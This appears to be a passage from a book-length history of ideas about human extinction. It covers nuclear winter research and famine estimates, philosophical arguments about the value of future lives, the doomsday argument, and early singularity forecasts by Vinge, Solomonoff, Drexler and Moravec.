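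Soot absorbs visible sunlight but lets much of the infrared heat from the ground escape into space, so the surface cools as it does at night. Land cools within days, while the oceans, which store far more heat, cool by only a few degrees. Crops then fail because of frost, dim light and lack of rain. Even slight cooling can damage them. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 lowered the world's average temperature by about 1 °C, and the next year Europe and North America had hard frosts in summer. Sagan noted that a fall of 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

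### The 1983 studies

Sagan and four colleagues made the first calculation of the cooling, using models they had developed for volcanic eruptions. Their paper, Turco, Toon and colleagues' *Nuclear winter* (1983), became known as TTAPS, from the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan. They tried several dozen imaginary wars. Sagan picked out five for the readers of Foreign Affairs:

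| War | Megatons | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Missile silos and other military targets | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets, pessimistic assumptions about dust | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Everything, pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

In the baseline war, the average inland temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −20 °C after a month and was still below normal after 300 days. Daylight fell to a few per cent of its usual level. In the 10,000-megaton war it fell to 0.1 per cent, too dark for plants to grow at all.

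Most of the smoke in Sagan's baseline scenario came from burning suburbs. The fires burned 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, with 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 3.6 per cent of the fuel rose as smoke, producing 124 million tonnes. They also burned 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre and 1.1 per cent rising as smoke, which added about 13 million tonnes. Rural fires brought the total to over 200 million tonnes. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at roughly 100 million. Nobody had measured how much smoke a burning modern city gives off, so the two percentages were estimates from earlier fires.

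The most surprising result was that a war on cities alone, using less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic arsenals, still brought months of freezing temperatures. Sagan concluded that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He also pointed out that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker within about ten days. The superpowers had unintentionally built something like Kahn's Doomsday Machine.

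Martin thought the cities-only war was easy to misread, because it involved a thousand bombs on a great many urban areas, each of the right size to burn, while any militarily realistic attack with 100 megatons would set fire to relatively few cities. The TTAPS model was also one-dimensional. It treated the atmosphere as a single column, with no winds to spread the smoke or carry warm air inland from the sea. Sagan estimated that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C.

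The ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, published a companion paper on the biological effects. They drew on a meeting of 40 biologists in April 1983 and took the 10,000-megaton war as their main case. They suggested that the Northern Hemisphere might eventually have no human survivors, and that if the effects spread south, "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". The wording is as cautious as the "might possibly" of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

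Ehrlich's group listed cold, darkness, radiation, ultraviolet light, epidemics and the collapse of farming, but Martin objected that they never explained how the last people would die. They applied temperatures calculated for northern land to the whole globe and left out ways of coping, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. Martin gave Tasmania as a counterexample, a southern island with hydroelectric power, many sheep and few people. His objection is hard to answer, and Arnold had made the same kind of objection to Szilard's radioactive dust.

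Martin thought the two sides disagreed partly about what they needed to prove. Ehrlich and Sagan thought they only needed to show that the worst might happen, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Many participants had also divided the same way in earlier disputes about the environment.

### Nuclear autumn

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at a national research centre in Colorado, at first helped support the theory. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984) used a three-dimensional model with winds and found that temperatures in the middle of continents could drop well below freezing within days, in any season. Two years later, Thompson and Schneider got a milder result after improving how they modelled the spread of smoke and its removal by rain. *Nuclear winter reappraised*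 (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in Foreign Affairs, argued that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original theory now had a vanishingly low probability. They also found no sharp threshold, and thought that summer after a war would be more like autumn than winter.

They did not mean that the effects would be harmless, and they resisted attempts to read their article as a rejection of the theory. Harvests can fail at autumn temperatures too, and Sagan had reported that a cooling of 12 to 15 °C would by itself eliminate wheat and maize in the United States.

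The TTAPS group revised its own estimates in *Climate and Smoke* (1990). It now expected midsummer temperatures on land in the northern mid-latitudes to fall by 10 to 20 °C on average, and by as much as 35 °C in places. The group had cut some estimates of the available fuel, such as building timber, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But it had raised its estimate of the soot from each tonne of fuel five- or sixfold, and it now thought that rain would immediately remove 10 to 25 per cent of the soot, rather than 25 to 50 per cent of the smoke. These changes largely cancelled out, which gives some support to the original result but less to the inputs behind it.

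Fires have since provided partial tests of the nuclear winter theory, showing that smoke can keep rising once it reaches the stratosphere, but that not every big fire sends it that high. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across southern Asia. The smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and cooled only the region nearby. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada entered the stratosphere and climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun heated it.

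Soviet officials cited the theory of nuclear winter to support their arms-control proposals, and President Reagan cited it to support missile defence. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) found no definitive evidence that the theory had changed either country's nuclear policy.

### How many would starve

Since 2007 most researchers have studied a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and they still disagree about its effect on the climate. In one simulation by Michael Mills and colleagues, such a war cooled the world by about 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model but found no nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how high the smoke rose, which depended on how much fuel each team assumed the cities contained and whether a firestorm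 formed. A third team, at Livermore, found that the smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study but that its effects ended sooner than Mills had estimated.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the famine that would follow a nuclear war. They combined climate, crop and fishery models, assumed that countries would stop trading food, and calculated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) gives their totals as over 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

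Xia's group assumed that the larger war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In their model, harvests fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Of 6.7 billion people, roughly 5.3 billion starved and 360 million died in the attacks, leaving about a billion alive. Australia still had enough food for its people, and New Zealand was also relatively lightly affected. If the Los Alamos team is right about smoke, these figures are much too high. They also leave out ways of producing food without much sunlight, which might save many people, and the breakdown of government and transport, which might kill many more.

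The US Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. It sets out four war scenarios for future modellers, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but the committee ran no models and excluded fallout. The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Uncertainty builds up from one step to the next and is especially large for the fires and for how societies would respond. The committee did not estimate how likely extinction was.

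Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked on an earlier simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, estimated the chance that such a war would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that the eruption of Toba, about 70,000 years ago, may have cooled the Earth by a similar amount, and people survived it with only stone tools. The war's smoke would start in the north, so survivors in places such as New Zealand could live on fish and poor harvests. Oman said that he might well be wrong and had never made such an estimate before. Some later papers suggest that Toba cooled the climate less than he assumed. If so, the fact that people survived it is weaker evidence that they would survive a nuclear war.

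The evidence therefore supports unprecedented mass death much better than it supports extinction. The main reservation is that the world's arsenals, which have shrunk from a peak of over 70,000 warheads to about 12,500, could grow again.

### The lives that extinction would prevent

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell, a writer for the New Yorker, gave one of the first long explanations of why it matters whether a war that could kill 5 billion people could also kill the rest. To argue that a nuclear war could cause extinction, he relied mainly on the loss of ozone, just as Crutzen and Birks were finding that the loss would be much smaller. His moral argument does not depend on how extinction happens. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he wrote, and he regarded extinction as a separate evil from billions of individual deaths.

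Schell admitted that nobody could be certain a war would cause extinction. He argued that people should still act as though extinction were certain, because the stake was infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". But disarmament might also carry a tiny risk of extinction, for instance by making a surprise attack more tempting. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and Schell's rule would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

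Sagan used a finite number instead. He supposed that the population would stay at its existing size, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last for ten million years, a typical period for a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, and with about 5 billion people in each, extinction would prevent some 500 trillion lives. That is a million times the toll of a war that killed 500 million. (Bostrom later reached far larger totals by counting people who might live in space.)

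The figure of ten million years is a guess. If humanity would otherwise have lasted only another 10,000 years, the total falls to 500 billion. With the ten-million-year figure, even a small probability of extinction matters. At Oman's higher estimate of 1 in 10,000, a full-scale war would prevent 50 billion future lives on average, about ten times the number of people who would starve. At his lower estimate, the two losses would be about equal. Whether extinction is the main reason to fear such a war therefore depends on how likely the war is to cause extinction, which is uncertain, and on whether unborn people should be counted this way at all.

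The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) without a calculation. He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the opposite. In 1984 the first war would have killed about 4.7 billion people, and the second only about 48 million more. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the descendants of the first war's survivors could account for nearly all of human history.

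He expected utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent all future human happiness. He expected others to agree because they cared more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which might have barely begun. But his comparison depends on the 1 per cent being able to recover. If they died out within a few generations, or lived in misery from then on, the second outcome would be nearly as bad as the third.

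In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to make a version of the comparison. Most thought the first difference was greater, as Parfit had predicted. Fewer than a quarter of those asked the question without further information agreed with him. When the researchers added that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived, more than three-quarters agreed. People seem to disagree with Parfit partly because they are not thinking about the future, or do not expect it to be good.

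### Does anybody lose?

The obvious objection to counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people is that people who never exist lose nothing. Someone killed in a war had a life and plans for it, but a person who is never born has no interests to harm. The philosopher Jan Narveson had argued in the 1970s that making people happy is morally good, while making happy people is morally neutral. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be terrible because it killed billions of people, and the absence of future generations would add nothing to the harm.

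Parfit replied that the same principle gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a government uses up a resource, and people living two hundred years later are poorer for it. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so almost none of those later people would have existed without it. None of them can say that it made them worse off. If an act is bad only when it is worse for a particular person, the government has done nothing bad to them, which is hard to believe.

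This refutes the simplest form of the objection, but it does not show that extinction is bad. Someone can think it better for any future people to be well off and still see no reason to make sure that anyone exists.

Another reply is that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, even though a child who is never born cannot benefit from being spared it. If suffering in a possible life counts against creating it, happiness in a possible life should apparently count in favour of creating it. Defenders of Narveson's view answer that the suffering child, once born, has a complaint, while the happy child who is never born has none. This position is coherent, but philosophers still argue over whether it explains the difference between the two cases or only restates it.

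Counting every possible life creates its own problem, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the total amount of happiness matters, then for any population with excellent lives, some enormously larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit never found a theory that avoided this conclusion without other serious problems. Sagan's multiplication relies on adding up value across lives in this way, but Parfit's comparison can hold without it, because someone can value art or knowledge without thinking that twice as many people are twice as good.

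### Symbolic immortality

Schell had also argued that the prospect of extinction harms people who are already alive. They marry, write books and take part in politics in a world they inherited and expect to pass on, and these activities lose some of their point if humanity may not survive.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962, developed this idea furthest, in *The Broken Connection* (1979). People know that they will die, he argued, and they live with the knowledge by feeling part of something that will continue. He called this feeling symbolic immortality and described five sources of it:

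- children and later descendants
- religious belief in a life beyond death
- works, and influence on other people
- the natural world, which will still be there
- moments of such intense experience that time and death seem to disappear.

Harrington had treated such consolations as poor substitutes for not dying, but Lifton thought they met a permanent and healthy need. He held that nuclear weapons threatened them even if never used, because people could no longer assume that humanity would survive. A composer can hope to be heard a hundred years from now only if he expects people to be alive then. Descendants and works depend on human survival, but Lifton thought that confidence in nature and religion would suffer as well. He expected people to rely more on intense experience, which doesn't require a future.

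His claim rests on interviews and his reading of the culture around him, and it is difficult to test. American birth rates do not fit it very well. In 1957, three years after the Bravo test, American women were having an average of about 3.7 children, the highest figure of the baby boom. People can have children and still worry about their future, but if fear of the bomb had seriously weakened the hope of living on through descendants, some sign of it should have appeared in the birth rate.

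Lifton's argument can answer the claim that nobody loses from extinction, but only when people expect the end or at least fear it. If a war came without warning and killed everybody in an afternoon, nobody would have had time to feel that their work was pointless. Someone who thinks this would still be worse than a war with survivors needs another reason, perhaps the projects that would remain unfinished.

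### The doomsday argument

About 100 billion people have been born so far. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people are born too, everyone alive today is among the first 0.02 per cent of all the people who will ever live. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in the early 1980s that such an early position would be a surprising coincidence, and therefore evidence against such a long future. Carter did not publish the argument, but John Leslie, a philosopher in Canada, did so from 1989 and became its chief defender.

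Suppose that the total number of people ever born will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that someone optimistic about human survival gives the smaller total a probability of 1 per cent. That person treats their own place in the order of births, roughly number 100 billion, as a random draw from all the places there will ever be. That place is a thousand times more likely to be drawn if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion.

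| | 200 billion births | 200 trillion births |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of drawing any one place | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Relative weight | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 99 × 1 = 99 |
| Probability afterwards | 1,000/1,099 = 91% | 99/1,099 = 9% |

The probability that half of all the humans who will ever live have already been born rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion would be born in less than 800 years.

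The arithmetic is an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, so the dispute is over the assumptions. The argument multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand, but the starting odds must come from elsewhere. Someone who first gives the smaller total a probability of one in a million ends up giving it about one in a thousand.

Dennis Dieks and others objected that the argument leaves out the evidence of one's own existence. The more people who ever live, the more chances there are to be one of them. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so it should get a thousand times the weight, which raises 99 in the table to 99,000. The smaller total then has a weight of 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1 per cent, the same probability it started with.

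This cancels the doomsday argument perfectly. But if two theories of the universe fit the observations equally well, and one implies a trillion times as many people, anyone who accepts the objection should also be almost certain of that theory without doing an experiment. Some philosophers accept this consequence, and others find it as hard to believe as the doomsday argument.

It is also unclear who belongs in the group. Including earlier species of human would change everyone's place in the birth order. If people's descendants alter themselves until they no longer count as human, as Ettinger hoped, human births could stop without the population dying out. Nobody drew the reader's birth at random from all past and future births. Leslie himself allowed that the argument is weaker if the future is not yet settled, because there may then be no fact about the total number of humans for the evidence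 to bear on.

Critics often add, correctly, that a Roman who reasoned this way would have been wrong. Leslie answered that if everybody in history used the argument to bet that they were not among the first 1 per cent of people, 99 per cent of them would win, and a Roman would be one of the unlucky few. His answer works if a person today has no better evidence about their position than a randomly chosen human would have, which returns us to the dispute about random draws.

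If the argument is sound, it also weakens Sagan's. Doubling the number of future people doubles what humanity has to lose, but halves the weight that such a large future should get on the evidence. The two effects roughly cancel, so the largest estimates of future population no longer automatically dominate the calculation.

### Gott's and Leslie's estimates

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simpler version, which requires no initial probabilities, in Nature in 1993. If an observer sees something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of its time has already passed. In that case, its remaining time is between one thirty-ninth of its present age and 39 times that age. *Homo sapiens* was then thought to be about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave it a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

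Gott had tried the method on the Berlin Wall. When he visited in 1969, the wall was eight years old, and he reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He also applied the method to human births and got a lower limit of 1.8 billion more births, which the world passed in about 2006. Neither result tests the method much, because the first prediction had an even chance of being right and the second had a 97.5 per cent chance.

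Gott's rule fails when there is better evidence. It gives a one-day-old baby a 97.5 per cent chance of dying within 39 days, which is absurd to anyone who knows how long people live. The rule is more tempting for humanity because nobody has a comparable record for technological civilisations. But people do know something about nuclear arsenals, diseases and asteroids, and humanity's 200,000 years of survival before the hydrogen bomb are poor evidence of how long it will last now.

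Leslie tried to take such evidence into account in *The End of the World* (1996). He reviewed the known dangers, including nuclear and biological war, damage to the environment, comets, accidents in physics experiments and the replacement of people by intelligent machines. He estimated the chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at about 30 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.07 per cent a year, or 7 per cent a century.

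The figure was Leslie's personal judgement, not a sum of separate risks. He believed that the doomsday argument should raise anybody's estimate of the danger, so a reader who rejects the argument has a reason to choose a lower number. Even if humanity survives the full five centuries, that would not show he was wrong, since he gave survival a probability of 70 per cent.

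## 1983 to 1993: the singularity takes its modern form

In January 1983, while Sagan and his colleagues were working on nuclear winter, Vernor Vinge wrote a column for the magazine Omni. Vinge was a novelist and a mathematics professor at San Diego State University, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a singularity "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to keep the world simple enough to understand.

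Vinge had run into this problem in the 1960s. He sold a story about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain, then proposed a sequel about a human. The editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Von Neumann had spoken of technological progress in general, but Vinge attributed the singularity specifically to the creation of something more intelligent than people. In the passage, he gave no date beyond "soon" and did not explain how it would happen. Over the next five years, an AI researcher, an engineer and a roboticist supplied much of the missing detail.

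### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff had spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he expressed Good's feedback loop as equations.

He expected researchers to first find a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. Machines that could improve themselves and read English would follow within five or ten years, and a machine with roughly human ability in certain fields a few years after that. Within about another decade, people could build enough copies to match the entire computer science community.

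Let c be the size of that community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computers get cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and substituting the result back into the first gives

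dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. This hyperbolic growth means c reaches infinity at a finite date, however little anyone spends. The wait is about 4½ years with a budget R of 1, 11 years with 0.1 and 21½ years with 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion, but at the rate of progress he assumed, the price would fall to $100 million by 2025. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the "infinity point" would come in about 2036.

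| Years after 2025 | Size of the research community |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 |
| 9.8 | 10 |
| 10.9 | 100 |
| 11.0 | no finite value |

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold. Even that claim is weaker than it looks, because the equations leave out the time it takes to build anything. In his model the community reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, but making a batch of advanced chips takes around three months.

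They also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping chips improving at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because each improvement had become harder to find. This rising difficulty slows Solomonoff's explosion but does not prevent it. Chips became a few million times denser over the same period. If difficulty keeps rising with density at that rate, the community grows at a speed proportional to about the 1.7th power of its size instead of the square, and with any power above 1 its size still becomes infinite at a finite date. Good had left open whether improvements would get harder faster than machines got better at finding them. By these figures they would not, although that could change as chips approach physical limits.

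In an afterthought, Solomonoff admitted his estimated price for a brain might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would delay his forecasts by 6 to 13 years. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, because the parts of one large machine would share ideas far better than separate people can. He expected a general theory of problem solving to come first and called it the most critical bottleneck, but engineers had no such theory when they built machines that could read English and do useful work on improving AI.

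He worried that people might have to absorb something like relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year, when they had managed nuclear energy badly over several decades. He did not predict extinction or immortality.

### Drexler's two uses for one machine

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT, connected thinking machines with the defeat of ageing. In May 1985 he described to a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe a technology that could let people live indefinitely in perfect health. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) insisted that he had started by asking what engineers would eventually be able to build, not from a wish to live indefinitely.

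Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, proposed the assembler, a machine the size of a large molecule that would put molecules together in whatever arrangement its program specified. He argued that doctors could use assemblers to build cell repair machines. These would need to reach a damaged cell, recognise its faulty molecules, take them apart and build new ones. Living things already do each of these. White blood cells move through tissue, viruses enter cells, antibodies recognise molecules by touch, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and dividing cells make every molecule they contain.

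Drexler also explained how a repair machine could repair DNA better than nature does. Suppose that mutations have changed one letter in every million of each cell's DNA. The machine couldn't tell from one strand which letters were wrong, but it could compare the same stretch of DNA from three cells and correct any letter that disagreed with the other two. This would fail only where two strands had mutated in the same place, and the chance of that at any given letter is about one in a million million. With five strands, the chance of failure is about one in a million million million.

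Drexler regarded ageing as a physical disorder like any other, caused by damaged molecules and misplaced structures. He thought people who survived until the machines arrived could regain youthful health and, barring severe accidents, keep it for almost as long as they liked. He accepted that a machine could not restore memories once the structure that held them was gone.

The natural examples show that each operation is possible, but not that anyone can combine them in one programmable device. Drexler conceded that programming the device would be harder than building it. He wrote that a pessimist might expect the work to take a hundred or a thousand years, and a committed pessimist a million. Even then, he argued, AI systems a million times faster than human engineers would finish it in one calendar year.

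In this argument, immortality depends on machines that can design things quickly, as Good's intelligence explosion does. But the calculation assumes that the whole million years of work would consist of thinking. If even one year in a thousand were spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond to treatment, the machines would still need a thousand years.

Drexler thought the same technology could also cause extinction in a new way. He imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce more than 68 billion assemblers. Within a day they would weigh a ton, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of materials first. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes his warning that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known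 as the grey goo problem.

A nuclear war would probably leave people alive in remote places, but a replicator that lived on plants and animals could follow them there. In the same paper, Robert Freitas later calculated that replicators consuming the biosphere would give off a lot of heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. That gives a defender more time than Drexler suggested, but it doesn't show that the defence would work.

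Drexler thought assemblers could not be developed for medicine without also making new weapons possible. He expected military rivalry alone to make them almost inevitable, so he argued that people should try to control them. In 1990, Whole Earth Review printed a hostile article that called his followers a cult and his book their manifesto. As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Molecular engineers have had most of their success with modified proteins, DNA and RNA, which drift in water and work by chemistry, unlike the rigid machines Drexler proposed.

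### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he asked how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. He started with the retina because it was the part of the brain that neuroscientists understood best.

A later paper of his, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement, and the retina processes roughly ten images a second. Multiplying the three figures gives a billion instructions a second to match the retina.

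Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second by scaling up from the retina according to the brain's far greater number of nerve cells. In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that he had got one trillion in the 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain, and 100 trillion in the 1990s by scaling by volume instead of by number of cells, because most brain cells are larger than those in the retina.

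Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew tenfold twice in about 25 years. He believed that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every 20 years, and at that rate a tenfold error in the estimate moves the predicted date by less than seven years. An error of ten billion times would move it by 67. The method therefore tolerates large mistakes about the brain, provided that the rest of the brain does roughly the kind of work the retina does. Moravec had no independent evidence of that. The retina also does more than he allowed for. Neuroscientists now distinguish many types of output cell, some of which respond to things other than edges and movement.

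*Mind Children* forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Both forecasts did well. In 2003 engineers at Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that speed in the late 2010s. None of these machines could think like a person when it was new, because nobody had written the software.

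Moravec had a plan for the software too. In Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, he proposed to follow the order in which animals evolved.

| Period | Comparable animal | Expected robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | Cooks and cleans by following a fixed program |
| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learns from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearses a task in simulation before trying it |
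| 2030–2040 | Human | Reasons as well as perceiving and moving |
| After 2050 | None | Replaces people in every essential task |

By 2010 the typical household robot was a vacuum cleaner. The training methods came closer to Moravec's schedule than the robots did, since engineers now train robots with rewards and in simulation. But reasoning came earlier than his table implies. He had explained why it might, and that explanation has held up better than his timetable. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand, so the abilities that people find difficult are often easier to program.

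The final row did not alarm Moravec. He expected machines to move into space and leave the Earth to humans as a subsidised nature reserve, much as Bernal had imagined a human zoo. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's children, and thought it natural for children to replace their parents. People who share that attitude may not mind if no biological humans remain, but others will want to know why the machines would keep subsidising the reserve.

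### Leaving the body

*Mind Children* also describes a way for individuals to join the machines. In Moravec's best-known scene, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. The patient has a button that switches between the living layer and the simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the living layer and starts on the next one. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

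Like Evan Cooper in 1962, Moravec held that a person is a pattern. "The rest is mere jelly," he wrote. Uploading also had an advantage over Drexler's cell repair, which could not save someone whose body was destroyed in a plane crash. Because a computer can keep backup copies, an uploaded person would lose only the memories formed since the last backup.

The button is meant to reassure the patient, but a perfect imitation of the speech areas would report that nothing had changed whether or not anybody was still experiencing anything. The result is easier to accept because two complete copies never exist during the gradual procedure. But the surgeon could later use the same measurements to build a second copy, which would again raise the question of which one is the original.

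Moravec thought that even if uploading worked, the uploaded person might not last. He expected competition to force uploaded minds to replace one part of themselves after another, until their old memories and interests survived only in an archive.

### The Extropians

In 1988 two young philosophers in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom Bell (who wrote as T. O. Morrow), started a magazine called Extropy. They coined the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and used it to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The magazine's readers, who became known as Extropians, discussed cryonics, cell repair, uploading and thinking machines as parts of one programme, at first in the magazine and from 1991 on an e-mail list.

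More set out the members' common outlook in a list of principles, including boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism" and spontaneous order, the economists' term for arrangements that emerge without planning. He had already helped to organise cryonics in Britain, and he later ran Alcor. The movement gave transhumanism a name, a regular meeting place and much of its modern vocabulary.

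The movement paid less attention to extinction. Members who had read Drexler knew about runaway replicators, but the movement was committed to optimism and suspicious of central control, which made it hard to consider whether somebody ought to stop a dangerous experiment. That changed in the 1990s, when the e-mail list attracted younger members such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who became known mainly for writing about the dangers.

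### "Within thirty years"

In March 1993 Vinge spoke at a NASA symposium in Ohio. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways it might happen:

- computers become intelligent by themselves
- large networks "wake up", together with their users
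- links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman
- biologists improve the human brain.

The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on the hardware trend that Moravec had plotted. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years. To keep his forecast from shifting as the years passed, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

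These are two different forecasts. The first expired in March 2023, and the second runs to the end of 2030. Vinge gave no probabilities, and when he said he would be surprised, he could have meant a chance of one in five or one in a hundred.

He expected a sudden change because of how evolution works. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because each new design has to be tested in the real world. People can try out designs in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. This is a good reason to expect faster design, but mental trials are often wrong, which is why people still test aircraft and drugs in the real world.

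Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building artificial intelligence, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the brain. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers began doing so in 1998, and for some years the teams beat both people and programs. Then the programs improved until a human partner added almost nothing. Vinge also thought the internet might reach the singularity before anything else. Instead, it supplied most of the text that engineers used to train the AI systems of the 2020s.

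### What Vinge expected to see first

Vinge named several signs to watch for. Hardware would pass the power of the brain before anyone wrote the software. The software would take many false starts, and in the meantime the critics of machine intelligence would have "good press". Automation would reach higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would spread faster. Vinge recalled that a new idea took decades to become familiar when he began writing, but about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. Other artists would start to have the novelists' problem, as when comic-book writers found it hard to amaze readers who could see the same effects everywhere.

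Vinge also described what he expected to happen if he was wrong. Some scientists thought that a single nerve cell did far more computing than Moravec had assumed. If so, the largest computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak to match a human brain. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that a computer program could not produce a mind at all. If any of them was right, Vinge expected a golden age of very powerful machines that never developed minds. Hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips.

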